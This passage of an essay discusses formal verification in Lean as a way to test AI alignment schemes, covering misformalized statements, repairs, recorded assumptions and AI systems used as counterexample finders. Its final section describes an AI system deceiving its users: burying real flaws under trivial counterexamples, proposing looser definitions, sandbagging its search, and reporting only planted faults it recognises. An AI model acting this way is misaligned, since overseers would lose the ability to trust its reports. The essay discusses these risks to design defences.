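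They should then retell it without formal vocabulary, working from the run itself because an AI system's summary of its own witness may leave out the detail that matters. The split deletion might become: "A user has one photograph of her grandmother. The assistant replaces it a strip at a time, in 100 edits, without asking the user. Afterwards the undo command brings back only the last strip." The scheme's authors can now say whether they had such a computer in mind and whether they meant to prevent this loss, and then go through the other questions from the section on conditions.

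In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that a Lean certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for human scepticism. He describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists until compelled to agree. I think this undervalues Lean, which checks whether a formal proof is valid far more thoroughly than any reader. But Lean can't check whether the formalization matches what the authors meant, so a person has to be the sceptic about that.

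Reviewers should expect to find mistakes in the formal statement. Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the whole library, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results mainly reveals misformalized statements. This fits the earlier calculation showing that even a low error rate can make most refutations spurious.

When the statement is at fault, the repair should address the reason for the failure, not just exclude the counterexample. Excluding N = 1 from Green's question would not be enough, because A = {1, 3} and B = {2, 4} give another counterexample at N = 4, where the sums 3, 5, 5 and 7 are all prime. The library's contributors instead restricted the question to sufficiently large N, which is what Green meant.

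After that repair, no single value of N can refute the statement, since its defenders can always say that N wasn't large enough. A safety claim restricted to "sufficiently well-trained" systems would have the same problem, so its authors should say how much training is sufficient. People should also rerun the test facts after every repair, in case a new hypothesis has made the conditions impossible to meet.

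If the next search finds no counterexample, that is weak evidence that the repaired scheme works. GPT-6 Astra proved each of two Erdős conjectures in only one of three attempts. In Epoch AI's main run, with $300 per problem, it settled 2 of the 68 conjectures, and four other models settled none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the results, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 by October 29.

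### What alignment lacks

These methods rely on work that mathematicians have done over many years. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, from more than 700 contributors. Anyone can use a Mathlib definition in a new proof, so people are likely to run into any mistakes in it. No comparable library defines "harm", "approval" or "honest".

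Test facts also establish less in alignment than in mathematics. Mathematicians agree that the whole numbers have polynomial growth, so a definition that implies otherwise is wrong. There is no such agreement about whether a user who taps "yes" on a summary she has only skimmed has given approval. A test fact about that case records someone's decision about what "approved" should mean. It can show that the formal statement departs from that decision, but not that the decision was bad.

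The mistakes in formalizing alignment schemes will probably be of a different kind too. Of the 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed in Google DeepMind's library, 252 were errors in translating mathematical text that was accurate and explicit. Only 23 came from unstated conventions and 16 from mistakes in the source. I expect unstated assumptions to cause a much larger share in alignment, where the prose is less exact. Such mistakes are also harder to fix, because a Lean expert can't correct them without knowing what the authors meant.

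A scheme's authors, unlike Erdős, can usually be asked what they meant. But they have reputations to protect, and may sincerely but wrongly remember having assumed whatever would save their scheme. One precaution is to mix the witness with several harmless runs and some clear failures, and ask the authors to classify each run as harmless or a failure before they learn which one breaks the formal statement. This works only if they haven't heard about the counterexample.

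A stronger remedy is for them to record their assumptions before the search, along with the allowed and forbidden runs suggested earlier. For the approval scheme, they could state whether the computer keeps every old version of a file, whether the assistant may lie, and whether the rule covers the combined effect of many small steps. The answers about old versions and combined effects would have settled the dispute over the split deletion.

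Feng and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps. They took 85 pairs of informal and formal statements whose faithfulness depends on context, and withheld the context. GPT-6 Astra identified only 28% of the pairs as impossible to decide without it, and gave a definite verdict on the rest. It judged 97% of the pairs correctly when given context that made them faithful, and all of them correctly when given context that made them unfaithful. The model could apply a stated assumption but usually failed to detect that one was missing. An AI system that looks for counterexamples to a loosely worded scheme may likewise fill the gaps without reporting the assumptions it has added.

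Writing everything down is slow. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating that study's items. If this covers all 606 items and a person-month is 160 working hours, each item took about two hours, even though the items were short passages of textbook mathematics. Authors will also miss assumptions that have never occurred to them. Some may protect themselves by listing so many assumptions that the scheme guarantees almost nothing, though critics can see that. A research idea also often needs to change in its first months. Numbered versions, like the library's snapshots, would let authors add an assumption at any time, but an earlier counterexample would still count against the version it refuted.

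### When the AI system may be misleading its users

If the AI system that supplies the counterexample also wrote the formal statement, it will probably repeat any misreading when it translates the statement back into plain language. Somebody else therefore has to write the plain-language version and the second formalization.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user, and it groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with the malicious ones. Epoch AI also guards against tampering by running its AI systems in one isolated container and comparator in another, with no network access in either. Only the Lean source passes between them, so a system gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Mathlib. This protects the proof check but doesn't help if the same system wrote the trusted statement.

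People can use an AI system in these checks without trusting it completely. Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude Code. But the definition came from Mathlib, other people wrote some of the checkers, and dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof.

A misleading system could still do harm with valid counterexamples. It might report hundreds of trivial ones against the approval scheme, such as the assistant's unapproved "good morning", and then suggest a looser definition of "irreversible" that also permits real losses. People should therefore write the repairs themselves. They should also keep looking after they find one mistake, because an obvious error could draw attention away from a subtle one. On items with exactly two defects, GPT-6 Astra found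 just one of them 68% of the time, compared with the 48% that Feng and colleagues would expect if finding one had no effect on finding the other.

A system that conceals counterexamples is harder to detect. It could write a formal statement that is too weak, or search without much effort, and its users would see only that it had found nothing. They can test for this by planting faults in versions of the scheme they give it, such as a definition that accepts approval after the fact. If the system misses those faults, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist. Reporting them all provides some reassurance, but a capable system might recognize the planted faults and report only those.
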